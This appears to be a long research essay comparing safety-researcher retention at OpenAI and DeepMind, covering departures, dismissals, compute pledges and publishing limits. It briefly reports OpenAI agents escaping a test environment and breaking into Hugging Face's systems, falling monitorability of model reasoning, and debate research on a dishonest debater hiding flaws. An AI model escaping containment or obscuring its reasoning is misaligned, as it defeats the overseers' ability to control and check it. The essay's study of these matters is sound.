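The departures in July 2026 were more serious. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left that month. Achiam resigned as chief futurist, and four days later news came that Johannes Heidecke, Weng's successor as head of safety systems, was also leaving. Heidecke had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and stayed through all the departures of 2024. He spent five years there, longer than either Leike or Geoffrey Irving spent at DeepMind.

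When Heidecke left, OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, putting them under Mia Glaese, within research. Chief research officer Mark Chen wrote in a memo to staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He told Wired that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. The Next Web reported that critics worried a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. It was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety staff under a head of research.

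None of the three departing leaders is known to have complained about safety. Gizmodo compared the job of safety leader at OpenAI to that of the drummer in Spinal Tap, a fictional band that keeps losing its drummers, but found no direct evidence that the company had pushed Heidecke out to speed up its products. Axios reported that OpenAI was changing many of its senior leaders before an expected stock market listing. The revenue chief was among those being replaced. One source called the changes a long-overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders, but was speaking about executives in general.

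The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, divided the team's work among existing teams and described the change as streamlining. OpenAI denies disbanding the team. Even if the report is right, it doesn't necessarily mean that anyone left the company or stopped testing models for the risks the team covered. But the report came only weeks after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

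### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: the researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and the programme manager Jasmine Wang. The newspaper's sources said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

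All three had done well-regarded safety work elsewhere before joining. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Balesni had helped start Apollo Research, and Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute after an internship at OpenAI in 2019. Wang returned to OpenAI in 2025, and the other two probably arrived that year or later. All three would count as losses under SignalFire's two-year retention measure.

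Much of their work was on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Korbak had looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in OpenAI's newest models, called Astra. He and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked METR to review the attack independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

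OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken the trust essential to its work. In a further statement on 9 October, it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as adding that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, but it did not say publicly what they were.

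The researchers answered on 8 October in an open letter to three groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano had by then joined. The letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responds to several allegations they had heard about, some only as rumours.

| Allegation or rumour | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|
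| They leaked concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a news site | They were not the source, and the article harmed their own efforts to get companies to agree limits on models that people can't monitor |
| Korbak communicated improperly with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the policies that existed during an unprecedented investigation |
| Balesni shared material with outsiders | His work required it; he removed sensitive details, kept his managers informed and coordinated with board members and senior executives |
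| Wang read an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
| They shared a memo meant for the board | OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe it rests on a mistaken assumption |

Korbak and Wang gave more detail in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Wang wrote that OpenAI cited her access to the executive's email as the reason.

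The researchers accept that Korbak and Balesni were in close contact with outsiders and that Wang opened a message she should not have seen, but they and OpenAI disagree about whether any of this broke the company's rules. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say it was still working them out during the investigation. The written policies and the results of the internal investigation could largely settle the question, but OpenAI has published neither.

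OpenAI's motive is even harder to establish. Balesni wrote on X that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before the company's short-term interests. In their more cautious joint letter, the three say that their dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, and they worry that OpenAI will use the affair as an excuse to end its work with METR. They do not claim that this was OpenAI's purpose.

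Some of the surrounding events support their suspicion. Altman had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators continuing access like that of employees, and within three weeks OpenAI dismissed the person who dealt with METR. Other events fit OpenAI's denial better. The company had just cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that failed its safety tests, which suggests it was willing to let safety concerns delay a product. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about pacing AI development, and there is no sign that the company dismissed people simply for signing.

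Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The last request would have been relevant in 2024, when Aschenbrenner, by his own account, also lost his job over material he had shared with outside researchers. Safety researchers often need outside experts to check their work, so unclear confidentiality rules may put them at greater risk of dismissal than other staff.

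### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, two days after the news of the dismissals, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had quit. He had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. In three and a half years at the company, he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

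Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that the errors become more dangerous as AI becomes more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who tried to make good choices, and blamed the pace at which the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He later told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was broken (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

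His proposed model was the nuclear power plant, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning are meant to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work like this, but other people do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring of models, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

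Robinson's complaint resembles Leike's from more than two years earlier. Both thought the rush to release products left too little room for safety, but they had seen different parts of the company. Leike ran research on future systems, while Robinson documented the risks of models OpenAI was about to release. Their agreement is better evidence of a lasting problem than either statement alone, although Robinson would certainly have known what Leike had said.

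### How many people cited safety

The table sorts the cases by type and by the reason given at the time or soon afterwards. The reason is the leaver's own for resignations and OpenAI's for dismissals and reorganisations. "None known" means no public explanation has been found.

| Date | Person or team | Type | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | William Saunders | Resignation | Safety |
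| April 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, Pavel Izmailov | Dismissal | Other: alleged leaks |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Resignation | Safety |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Resignation | Other: a personal project |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | Resignation | Safety |
| May 2024 | Superalignment | Reorganisation | Other: merged into wider research |
| May to August 2024 | Kirchner, Burns, Wu, Uesato, Bills, Burda, Markov | Resignation | None known |
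| August 2024 | John Schulman | Resignation | Other: hands-on research |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Resignation | Other: independence |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness | Reorganisation | None known |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng | Resignation | Other: a new start |
| November 2024 | Richard Ngo | Resignation | Other: doubts about the value of his work there |
| November 2024 | Steven Adler | Resignation | Safety |
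| Late 2025 | Andrea Vallone | Resignation | None known |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment | Reorganisation | None known |
| July 2026 | Sandhini Agarwal, Joshua Achiam, Johannes Heidecke | Resignation (presumed for Agarwal and Heidecke) | None known |
| July 2026 | Safety teams placed under Glaese | Reorganisation | Other: closer links with model development |
| July 2026 | Preparedness | Reorganisation, disputed | Other: streamlining |
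| October 2026 | Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Dismissal | Other: handling of sensitive information |
| October 2026 | David Robinson | Resignation | Safety |

The table includes 26 people, five of whom OpenAI dismissed. Of the other 21, five (24%) publicly cited safety as a reason for leaving, five gave other reasons, and 11 left for unknown reasons. The share who cited safety is also 24% (four of 17) if we exclude Kokotajlo, Brundage and Ngo, who worked on policy or governance, and Achiam, whose last job was chief futurist.

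A broader definition would raise the number. Brundage warned that no laboratory was ready for AGI, and Ngo's doubts about whether his work would benefit the world are close to a safety concern. Including both would raise the count to seven of the 21. Counting everyone who criticised OpenAI's approach to safety after leaving would also add some of the people the company dismissed.

Another reason five is probably too low is that many people had a motive to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing employees from criticising the company, and someone starting a job at another laboratory has little to gain from a public quarrel. But silence isn't evidence of a safety complaint. Schulman and Weng both gave ordinary career reasons for leaving, and some of the 11 may have had similar reasons.

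The list depends on press coverage and is incomplete. For example, it omits Cullen O'Keefe, who left in 2024 to direct research at the Institute for Law & AI. Reporters are more likely to notice team leaders and people who make accusations, so the true share of people who cited safety when they left could be below 24%, even if more of them privately worried about it.

Eighteen of the 26 left in 2024, one in 2025 and seven in the first ten months of 2026. The 2024 departures were therefore a distinct wave, and most came within a few months of Leike's resignation. The later departures were fewer but included people in charge of safety work. Between May 2024 and July 2026, OpenAI lost both leaders of Superalignment and two successive heads of safety systems, while Rohin Shah remained one of the leaders of DeepMind's safety team.

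## Whether corporate structure explains the difference

Google has paid DeepMind's bills since 2014, while OpenAI has had to find its own investors and customers. That may be why DeepMind kept more of its early safety researchers. The argument has four steps:

1. Google's money spared DeepMind from having to sell products.
2. Researchers under less commercial pressure have fewer reasons to leave.
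3. OpenAI had to raise capital and release products.
4. DeepMind therefore kept its safety staff, and OpenAI lost much of its own.

The argument's claims about money are broadly right for the years up to 2023, but its assumption about why researchers leave is much weaker. Anthropic sells products and depends on investors, as OpenAI does, yet it retains its staff about as well as DeepMind does.

### DeepMind under Google

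DeepMind had enough money when it started in 2010 but was short of it by the time Google bought the company, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis. Peter Thiel, an early investor, had stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis was not keen to join Google, but he disliked raising money. The reviewer thinks Hassabis gave up control so that he could be a scientist.

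The founders asked for safeguards in return. Google promised an ethics board, though DeepMind declined to reveal who sat on it. Hassabis has also said the sale agreement ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology, as Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

For several years DeepMind could spend far more than it earned. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. An owner willing to absorb losses like these had little reason to cut a small team working on the safety of AI systems that did not exist yet.

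DeepMind's leaders negotiated for more independence from Google, which funded the lab. Their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Alphabet, Google's parent, ended the talks in April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work.

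Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as an attempt to keep Google from falling behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months earlier, and Google feared for its search business. A year after the merger, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote in *Building for our AI future* that it had helped speed up work on the Gemini models. He then also moved Google Research's remaining model-building teams to DeepMind.

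From 2023, DeepMind was building one of Google's most important products, so the first step of the argument no longer held. By the summer of 2026, the pressure was intense. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that one engineer had been working 60-hour weeks for a long time. The engineers Nolan interviewed did not speak for the safety team, which had grown quickly in the first 16 months after the merger.

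### Hassabis gives up the chief executive role

On 5 August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), which contains memos to staff from both men. Hassabis was stepping down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He would still run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He wrote in his memo that AGI felt close and that he wanted time to "focus on the big picture".

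Nobody replaced him as chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and also took charge of Gemini. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that he had been at DeepMind for 13 years but had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, within the past year. In his own memo, Kavukcuoglu said that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed and that his main focus was delivering the planned Gemini models.

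Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced on the same day that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate scientific research. Three other senior researchers went with him, and Alphabet invested in the new company. A Google spokesperson said the Dean and Hassabis announcements were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell about 5%.

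Explaining why he left, Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Alphabet has had public shareholders for as long as it has owned DeepMind. Its search profits meant DeepMind did not have to earn money, but only while Alphabet's managers accepted this.

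Google's account is that Hassabis chose to step back. He had been handing over consumer products and Gemini for about a year, and he had always preferred science to management. A less flattering account is that Google wanted tighter control after its models fell behind. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to serious underperformance with a huge reorganisation. Both accounts could be true, because late products would make it easier for Google to move a chief executive who was already losing interest in them.

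Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that DeepMind was losing some of its independence by not getting a new chief executive. One called the change a small step in a longer trend. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep separate leaders and its research autonomy. The person running DeepMind now has a lower title and answers directly to the head of Google, which partly supports the engineers' account.

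### The move of the AI Responsibility team

Later in August, news came that Google also planned to move its AI Responsibility team, about 90 people, from DeepMind to its global affairs department in early September. That department handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some staff feared the team would lose independence and access, and would find it harder to spot dangers in new models. DIGITIMES mentions cybersecurity threats as one of the dangers.

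The planned move involved the Responsibility team, not the AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT), the technical research group whose retention this section examines. The two are easy to confuse because the DIGITIMES headline calls the Responsibility team an "AI safety team". Blueprint for Free Speech reports that some research teams would remain in DeepMind but does not name them. Victoria Krakovna, a member of ASAT, still described herself as a DeepMind researcher in November, two months after the planned move, which suggests that her team stayed.

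The move is still relevant to how Google treats safety work, because it reverses the direction of an earlier transfer. In April 2024 Pichai moved Responsible AI teams from Google Research into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Some of the 90 may have arrived then. By Google's 2024 reasoning, moving responsibility staff out of DeepMind should make their work harder. The move could also affect ASAT indirectly, since many teams across Google now share the work on the company's rules for severe risks.

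### How OpenAI paid for its research

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its founders said that freedom from financial obligations would help it focus on benefiting humanity. Its backers pledged $1 billion but donated only about $130 million. Even Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant, spread over three years, was small compared with the cost of training large models.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, more than 30 times the Open Philanthropy grant. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 the following year. Microsoft agreed to a much larger investment in January 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

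OpenAI's nonprofit board kept formal control throughout. It used this power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, then dropped the idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, appoints the company's directors and received a stake of about 26%. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. Ordinary shares replaced the capped returns. By August 2026 OpenAI was replacing senior executives ahead of an expected stock market listing.

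OpenAI needed outside capital, and needed more each time its models grew. But its reliance on products does not by itself explain why safety researchers left.

### Does commercial pressure drive researchers away?

Some of the people who left thought corporate structure explained the difference in retention. Jan Leike and David Robinson blamed the rush to release products, and the Financial Times linked the Anthropic split to tension over commercial interests.

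Paul Christiano, by contrast, ran OpenAI's alignment team when paying customers gave the company a financial reason to adopt the team's methods, and he left mainly to do theoretical work. Commercial pressure can bring safety researchers resources and influence if their methods improve the product. It is more likely to hurt people like Leike, whose research concerned systems that OpenAI could not sell yet.

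SignalFire's two-year retention rates allow a rough comparison of four companies. DeepMind and Meta could fund AI research from large advertising businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI relied on investors and sales of their models.

| Source of money | Company | Two-year retention | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising profits | DeepMind | 78% | 71% |
| Advertising profits | Meta | 64% | 71% |
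| Investors and model sales | Anthropic | 80% | 73.5% |
| Investors and model sales | OpenAI | 67% | 73.5% |

DeepMind and Meta, which have advertising profits behind them, retain slightly fewer of their staff on average than OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on investors. We would expect the opposite if a rich parent company were the main reason people stay. Retention also differs far more within each pair than between the two averages. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and Meta's figure covers its whole workforce, most of whom do not work on AI. Still, Anthropic is a serious counterexample, because its founders left OpenAI, started another company that needed billions of dollars from investors, and kept a larger share of their staff than either DeepMind or OpenAI.

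The 2026 departures from DeepMind also fit this explanation poorly, because many of those who left went to Anthropic and OpenAI, where the pressure to release products is at least as strong. Employees told Nolan that some of their colleagues were frustrated at falling behind in the race. A commercial race seems to drive some researchers away mainly when their own company is losing, though this probably applies less to safety staff.

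### Did departures rise after the merger?

The 2023 merger provides a test of this explanation within one company. If DeepMind's safety researchers stayed because they were free from commercial pressure, more of them should have left after the merger ended that freedom.

The table compares the main changes in structure with the known departures. OpenAI's figures from 2024 onward include some policy staff and the people it dismissed.

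| Period | Change at DeepMind | Known safety departures | Change at OpenAI | Known safety departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | None | None | None | None |
| 2019–2022 | Talks on independence fail | Jan Leike, Richard Ngo | Capped-profit company; Microsoft's first investment; product sales begin | Geoffrey Irving, Christiano, Chris Olah, Tom Henighan and others |
| 2023 | Merger with Google Brain | Irving | Microsoft's larger investment | None |
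| 2024 | More model-building teams join | None | None | 18 |
| 2025 | None | None | New ownership terms | 1 |
| 2026 | Hassabis steps back | Alex Turner, Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels | Preparations for a listing | 7 |

DeepMind's dated departures were more frequent after the merger, as predicted, with two in the six and a half years before it and four in the three and a half years after. But the team was also much larger after the merger, so the increase may simply reflect that more people were there to leave.

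A fairer test counts person-years, the number of people on the team multiplied by the years they worked there. Suppose the team grew steadily from three people in late 2016 to about 21 at the time of the merger, reached 40 in August 2024 and then stayed at that size. That gives about 77 person-years before the merger and 134 after it. If the rate of departures had not changed at all, the expected number after the merger would be

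$$6 \times \frac{134}{77 + 134} \approx 3.8$$

The actual number is four, so the known departures show no rise in the rate. But six cases are too few to rule one out. If the merger had doubled the rate, the expected number would have been only 4.7. The count may also be missing quiet departures from the early years, and including them would raise the earlier rate and make the prediction look worse.

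The merger does not explain the timing of the departures well either. Irving left eight months after it, but none of the reasons he gave was a grievance against DeepMind. The next known departure came two and a half years later. Turner left on 9 June 2026 and Chughtai in July, both before the announcement that Hassabis was stepping back, so they cannot have been reacting to it. Engels left a few weeks after the announcement, but his public explanation concerned the whole industry.

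Three departures in one summer could be due to chance rather than a delayed effect. If a team of 40 lost people at DeepMind's company-wide rate, three or more would leave in a three-month period about one time in eight.

The prediction fits better across all of DeepMind's research and engineering staff, since the steep fall in Zeki's hiring ratio began in the quarter of the merger. But weaker hiring and rivals' offers also contributed, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the merger.

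The timing of departures from OpenAI partly supports the structural explanation. The group that founded Anthropic left about 18 months after Microsoft's first investment, in the year OpenAI began selling GPT-3. But commercial pressure rose much further after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and no safety staff are known to have left in 2023. Only one is known to have left in 2025, when the ownership terms changed. The wave of departures in 2024 followed the board crisis and the dispute over computing power, and having investors does not by itself explain either event.

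### Broken promises as an alternative

Corporate structure could also matter because OpenAI had made unusually strong promises, and people who joined because of those promises may have left when they thought the company had broken them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity, and the nonprofit was supposed to keep investors from overriding that duty. DeepMind's staff worked for a subsidiary of an advertising company and had less reason to expect such protection.

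This reading explains the complaints from OpenAI better than commercial pressure alone does. Dario Amodei wrote in his notes that he discovered the Microsoft deal weakened the charter's promise to help a safer rival. Leike's team sometimes lacked computing power, although OpenAI had publicly promised it a fixed share. Both men accepted that OpenAI would build expensive models, and their objections were about the assurances it had given on how it would do so.

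One objection is that DeepMind's founders also sought guarantees. They obtained a ban on military use and the promise of an ethics board, then spent years seeking independence from Google, an effort that failed in 2021. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted safety to be "trustless", meaning not dependent on anyone's goodwill, but later decided to build trust with Google's leaders and have a say in decisions. If disappointed hopes drive safety researchers out, that failure should have driven some out of DeepMind, but no wave of departures followed.

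The reply is weaker than it looks, because most of these assurances were between Google and a few founders. Staff could not have relied much on an ethics board when they may not have known who was on it. Apart from Shane Legg, the early members of the safety team joined after Google bought DeepMind, so they knew who owned the company. Amodei and Christiano, by contrast, joined OpenAI when it was a nonprofit and were still there when it took on investors.

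Turner, a DeepMind researcher, did treat the old assurances as binding, and he resigned. He calls the company a failed experiment in responsible corporate governance. He says the decisive breaches came in February 2025, when Google removed its ban on AI for weapons and certain kinds of surveillance, and in 2026, when it signed the Pentagon deal. Hassabis co-wrote the 2025 announcement but said afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner argues that Hassabis's involvement in Google's decisions produced no binding limits in the final deal, though he accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse.

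Turner is an angry former employee, and he infers much of what happened among the executives from the result. Even so, his case fits broken promises better than commercial pressure on researchers, since he did not complain of product deadlines or a lack of resources for his own work. Ownership still mattered, because Google signed the contract and DeepMind had no independent power to refuse it. But OpenAI signed a similar deal without belonging to a larger company.

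The nonprofit's promises cannot explain both of OpenAI's waves of departures in the same way. Leike and most of his team joined in 2021 or later, when OpenAI already had a capped-profit company, a large investor and a product on sale, so they could hardly have expected a pure nonprofit. The promise that mattered most to them was probably OpenAI's July 2023 promise to give their team a share of its computing power, which a company with any legal form could have made and broken.

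## Whether research freedom explains the difference

Safety researchers may stay where they can do the research they think is important. This explanation fits Jan Leike's resignation well, because his team received only a small fraction of the computing power OpenAI had promised. It explains less about DeepMind, where several leading safety researchers stayed after their research freedom narrowed.

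Research freedom has four parts, and a laboratory can grant some of them without the others:

1. Choice of questions is the freedom to decide what to study, even if the answer has no use in a current product.
2. Computing power and staff are the means to carry out the research.
3. Permission to publish covers whether a paper may appear, and how far the company can change or delay it.
4. Influence on launches is the ability to change, delay or stop the release of a model because of what the research found.

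### Choice of questions

DeepMind let some of its safety researchers spend years on conceptual questions. The best example is Tom Everitt's research on causal models of incentives. The website of his research group, Causal Incentives, lists 20 papers from 2019 to 2024, 18 of which he co-wrote.

In a 2021 paper, Everitt, Shane Legg, Pedro Ortega and two others distinguished four things a designer might want to know about a system's incentives. The examples in the table again use the program that chooses articles to maximise clicks.

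| Concept | Question about a fact $X$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Would the program do better if it could observe $X$ before deciding? | It would choose better if it knew what a reader already thinks |
| Response incentive | Does the best decision depend on $X$? | It does best by showing different articles to readers whose past clicks suggest different opinions |
| Value of control | Would the program do better if it could set $X$ itself? | If people read more when it rains, it would gain from rain |
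| Control incentive | Can the program gain by changing $X$ through its decision? | It can change readers' opinions but not the weather |

The paper gives rules for answering each question using only the arrows in a diagram, not the strength of each effect. The rules are sound and complete. If they rule out an incentive, no system that fits the diagram has it, and if they allow one, at least one such system has it. A designer can therefore check a plan for dangerous incentives before anybody builds the system.

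Later papers extended this work. In 2022 Everitt, Sebastian Farquhar and Ryan Carey asked how to make a system pursue a goal by some means and not others, for example by holding people's attention without manipulating them. Papers from 2023 defined deception and proposed a way to discover whether a system contains an agent. In 2024 Everitt and Jonathan Richens showed that an agent can cope reliably with changed conditions only if it has learned a causal model of its surroundings. Legg and Victoria Krakovna each co-wrote some of the group's papers, and Farquhar now helps lead the safety team.

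In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar write that the team as a whole historically preferred conceptual approaches that might work even for superintelligence. It avoided current priorities for Gemini, which took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. But recently, they write, "we've changed our approach".

DeepMind's safety team gives three reasons for working on aligning Gemini. Today's models are probably similar enough to the systems that will speed up AI research that progress on one will carry over to the other. Choices made now may also affect how well developers can align later systems. And if AI advances very quickly, a Gemini model from the near future could itself drive AI research, so somebody has to align it. Deep Alignment, a newer part of the team, therefore works closely with the Gemini teams. It has studied which stages of training give Gemini its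 safety properties and why simple filters on the training data fail.

These are research reasons, and Shah and Farquhar present the change as the team's own decision. But Google was reorganising much of DeepMind around Gemini at the time, and the two leaders were trying to hire people, so they had little reason to mention any pressure.

The team also continued its conceptual work. Besides the causal research, it worked on debate, in which two AI systems argue and a weaker judge decides who is right. A dishonest debater can break an easy problem into many hard ones so that its opponent can't find the flaw. The team's solution is to let the opponent put a probability on each claim. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but its own tactic has made that impossible to work out. However, Shah said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the team usually plans only between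 three months and five years ahead, according to *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*.

OpenAI also gave its technical safety researchers a good deal of choice in what they studied. Paul Christiano's team spent a fifth of its effort on conceptual and debate research, and Superalignment's purpose was to study systems that did not exist yet. Policy researchers had more reason to complain. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Miles Brundage's job had narrowed over the years from a wide range of safety testing and governance questions to superhuman AI alone.

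When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI split up his AGI Readiness team. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he was handing some of the team's projects to the new Mission Alignment team. Platformer reported that OpenAI disbanded that team about 16 months later. Another policy researcher, who later resigned, was glad that OpenAI had supported work on neglected and slightly odd subjects but couldn't see a place to continue it there.

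### Computing power and staff

The largest documented gap between what was promised and what was done was in Superalignment's computing power. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The New Yorker reported that this was potentially worth more than a billion dollars.

About six people familiar with the team said it never received anything close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that it got a much smaller share through the company's normal budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but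 one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In a later New Yorker article, quoted by thezvi, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated that it had only between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. Team members believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but OpenAI disputes this.

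OpenAI also disputes what it promised, saying in 2024 that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company over several years, and that it was keeping its commitment. That account is hard to reconcile with an announcement about one team, and there is no public figure for the company's total safety computing to check whether it is keeping the commitment.

Even on the narrower reading, OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed several possibilities. The company's total computing power was also growing, so 1% of the total in 2024 was more than 1% of the total in July 2023. If the total had grown by a factor of $g$, a team with a share $s$ of it would have met a yearly target of $p$, measured against the July 2023 total, when

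$$g \ge \frac{p}{s}$$

| Reading of the pledge | Due in the first year | Growth needed if the team had 1% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | 10 to 20 times |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | 2.5 to 5 times |
| 1% or 2% for three years, then most of the rest | 1% to 2% | At most 2 times |

OpenAI can hardly have increased its computing power tenfold in the ten months the team existed, so it broke the pledge on the first reading and probably on the second. On the third, it could claim that the large allocation was not due until 2026. But according to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that account is right, OpenAI's leaders were not planning a large allocation later.

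Leike told the magazine that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". The dates are consistent with this. No safety researchers are known to have left OpenAI in 2023, and many left in 2024, once it was clear that they would not get the computing power. So the promise of research freedom may have kept people for a few months and then, when it was not kept, given them a reason to leave.

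The board crisis of November 2023 makes this harder to judge. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to computing power got worse afterwards, when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work, as he was the only member with enough political influence to get it more. A sixth said the problem had existed from the start. If the five are right, the shortage resulted partly from the conflict among OpenAI's leaders, so the two explanations overlap.

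The Superalignment team was also small, with about 25 members left when OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, the company had about 770 employees in November 2023 and 1,700 by October 2024. Superalignment therefore made up between 1.5% and 3.2% of the staff, roughly the same as its reported share of computing power. Since many employees need no computing power, a research team whose share only matched its share of staff was probably getting less per person than most research teams.

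There is no comparable figure for DeepMind. Its safety team grew by more than a third in 2023 and again in 2024. DeepMind does not seem to have publicly promised the team a fixed share of computing power, so nobody could resign over a broken promise of that kind.

### Permission to publish

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research by adding stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI had to wait six months. Nolan writes that the new process was meant to stop competitors from benefiting, and that it made it particularly difficult to publish work that revealed commercially valuable methods or weaknesses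 in Google's products. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere.

Nicholas Carlini left because of the approval process, announcing in March 2025, shortly before the newspaper's report, that he was moving to Anthropic. He had joined Google Brain in 2018 and came to DeepMind through the 2023 merger. He was not on the safety team. He studies adversarial machine learning, which is security research into ways to attack or mislead AI models.

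Carlini (2025) argues in *Career Update* that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no organisation can make enough progress alone. He also thinks scientific papers should be free of promotion and of the cautious wording lawyers prefer. He writes that DeepMind's leaders did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. He had kept publishing only because he was willing to "just force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praises his colleagues and immediate managers, and keeps the details of his complaints private.

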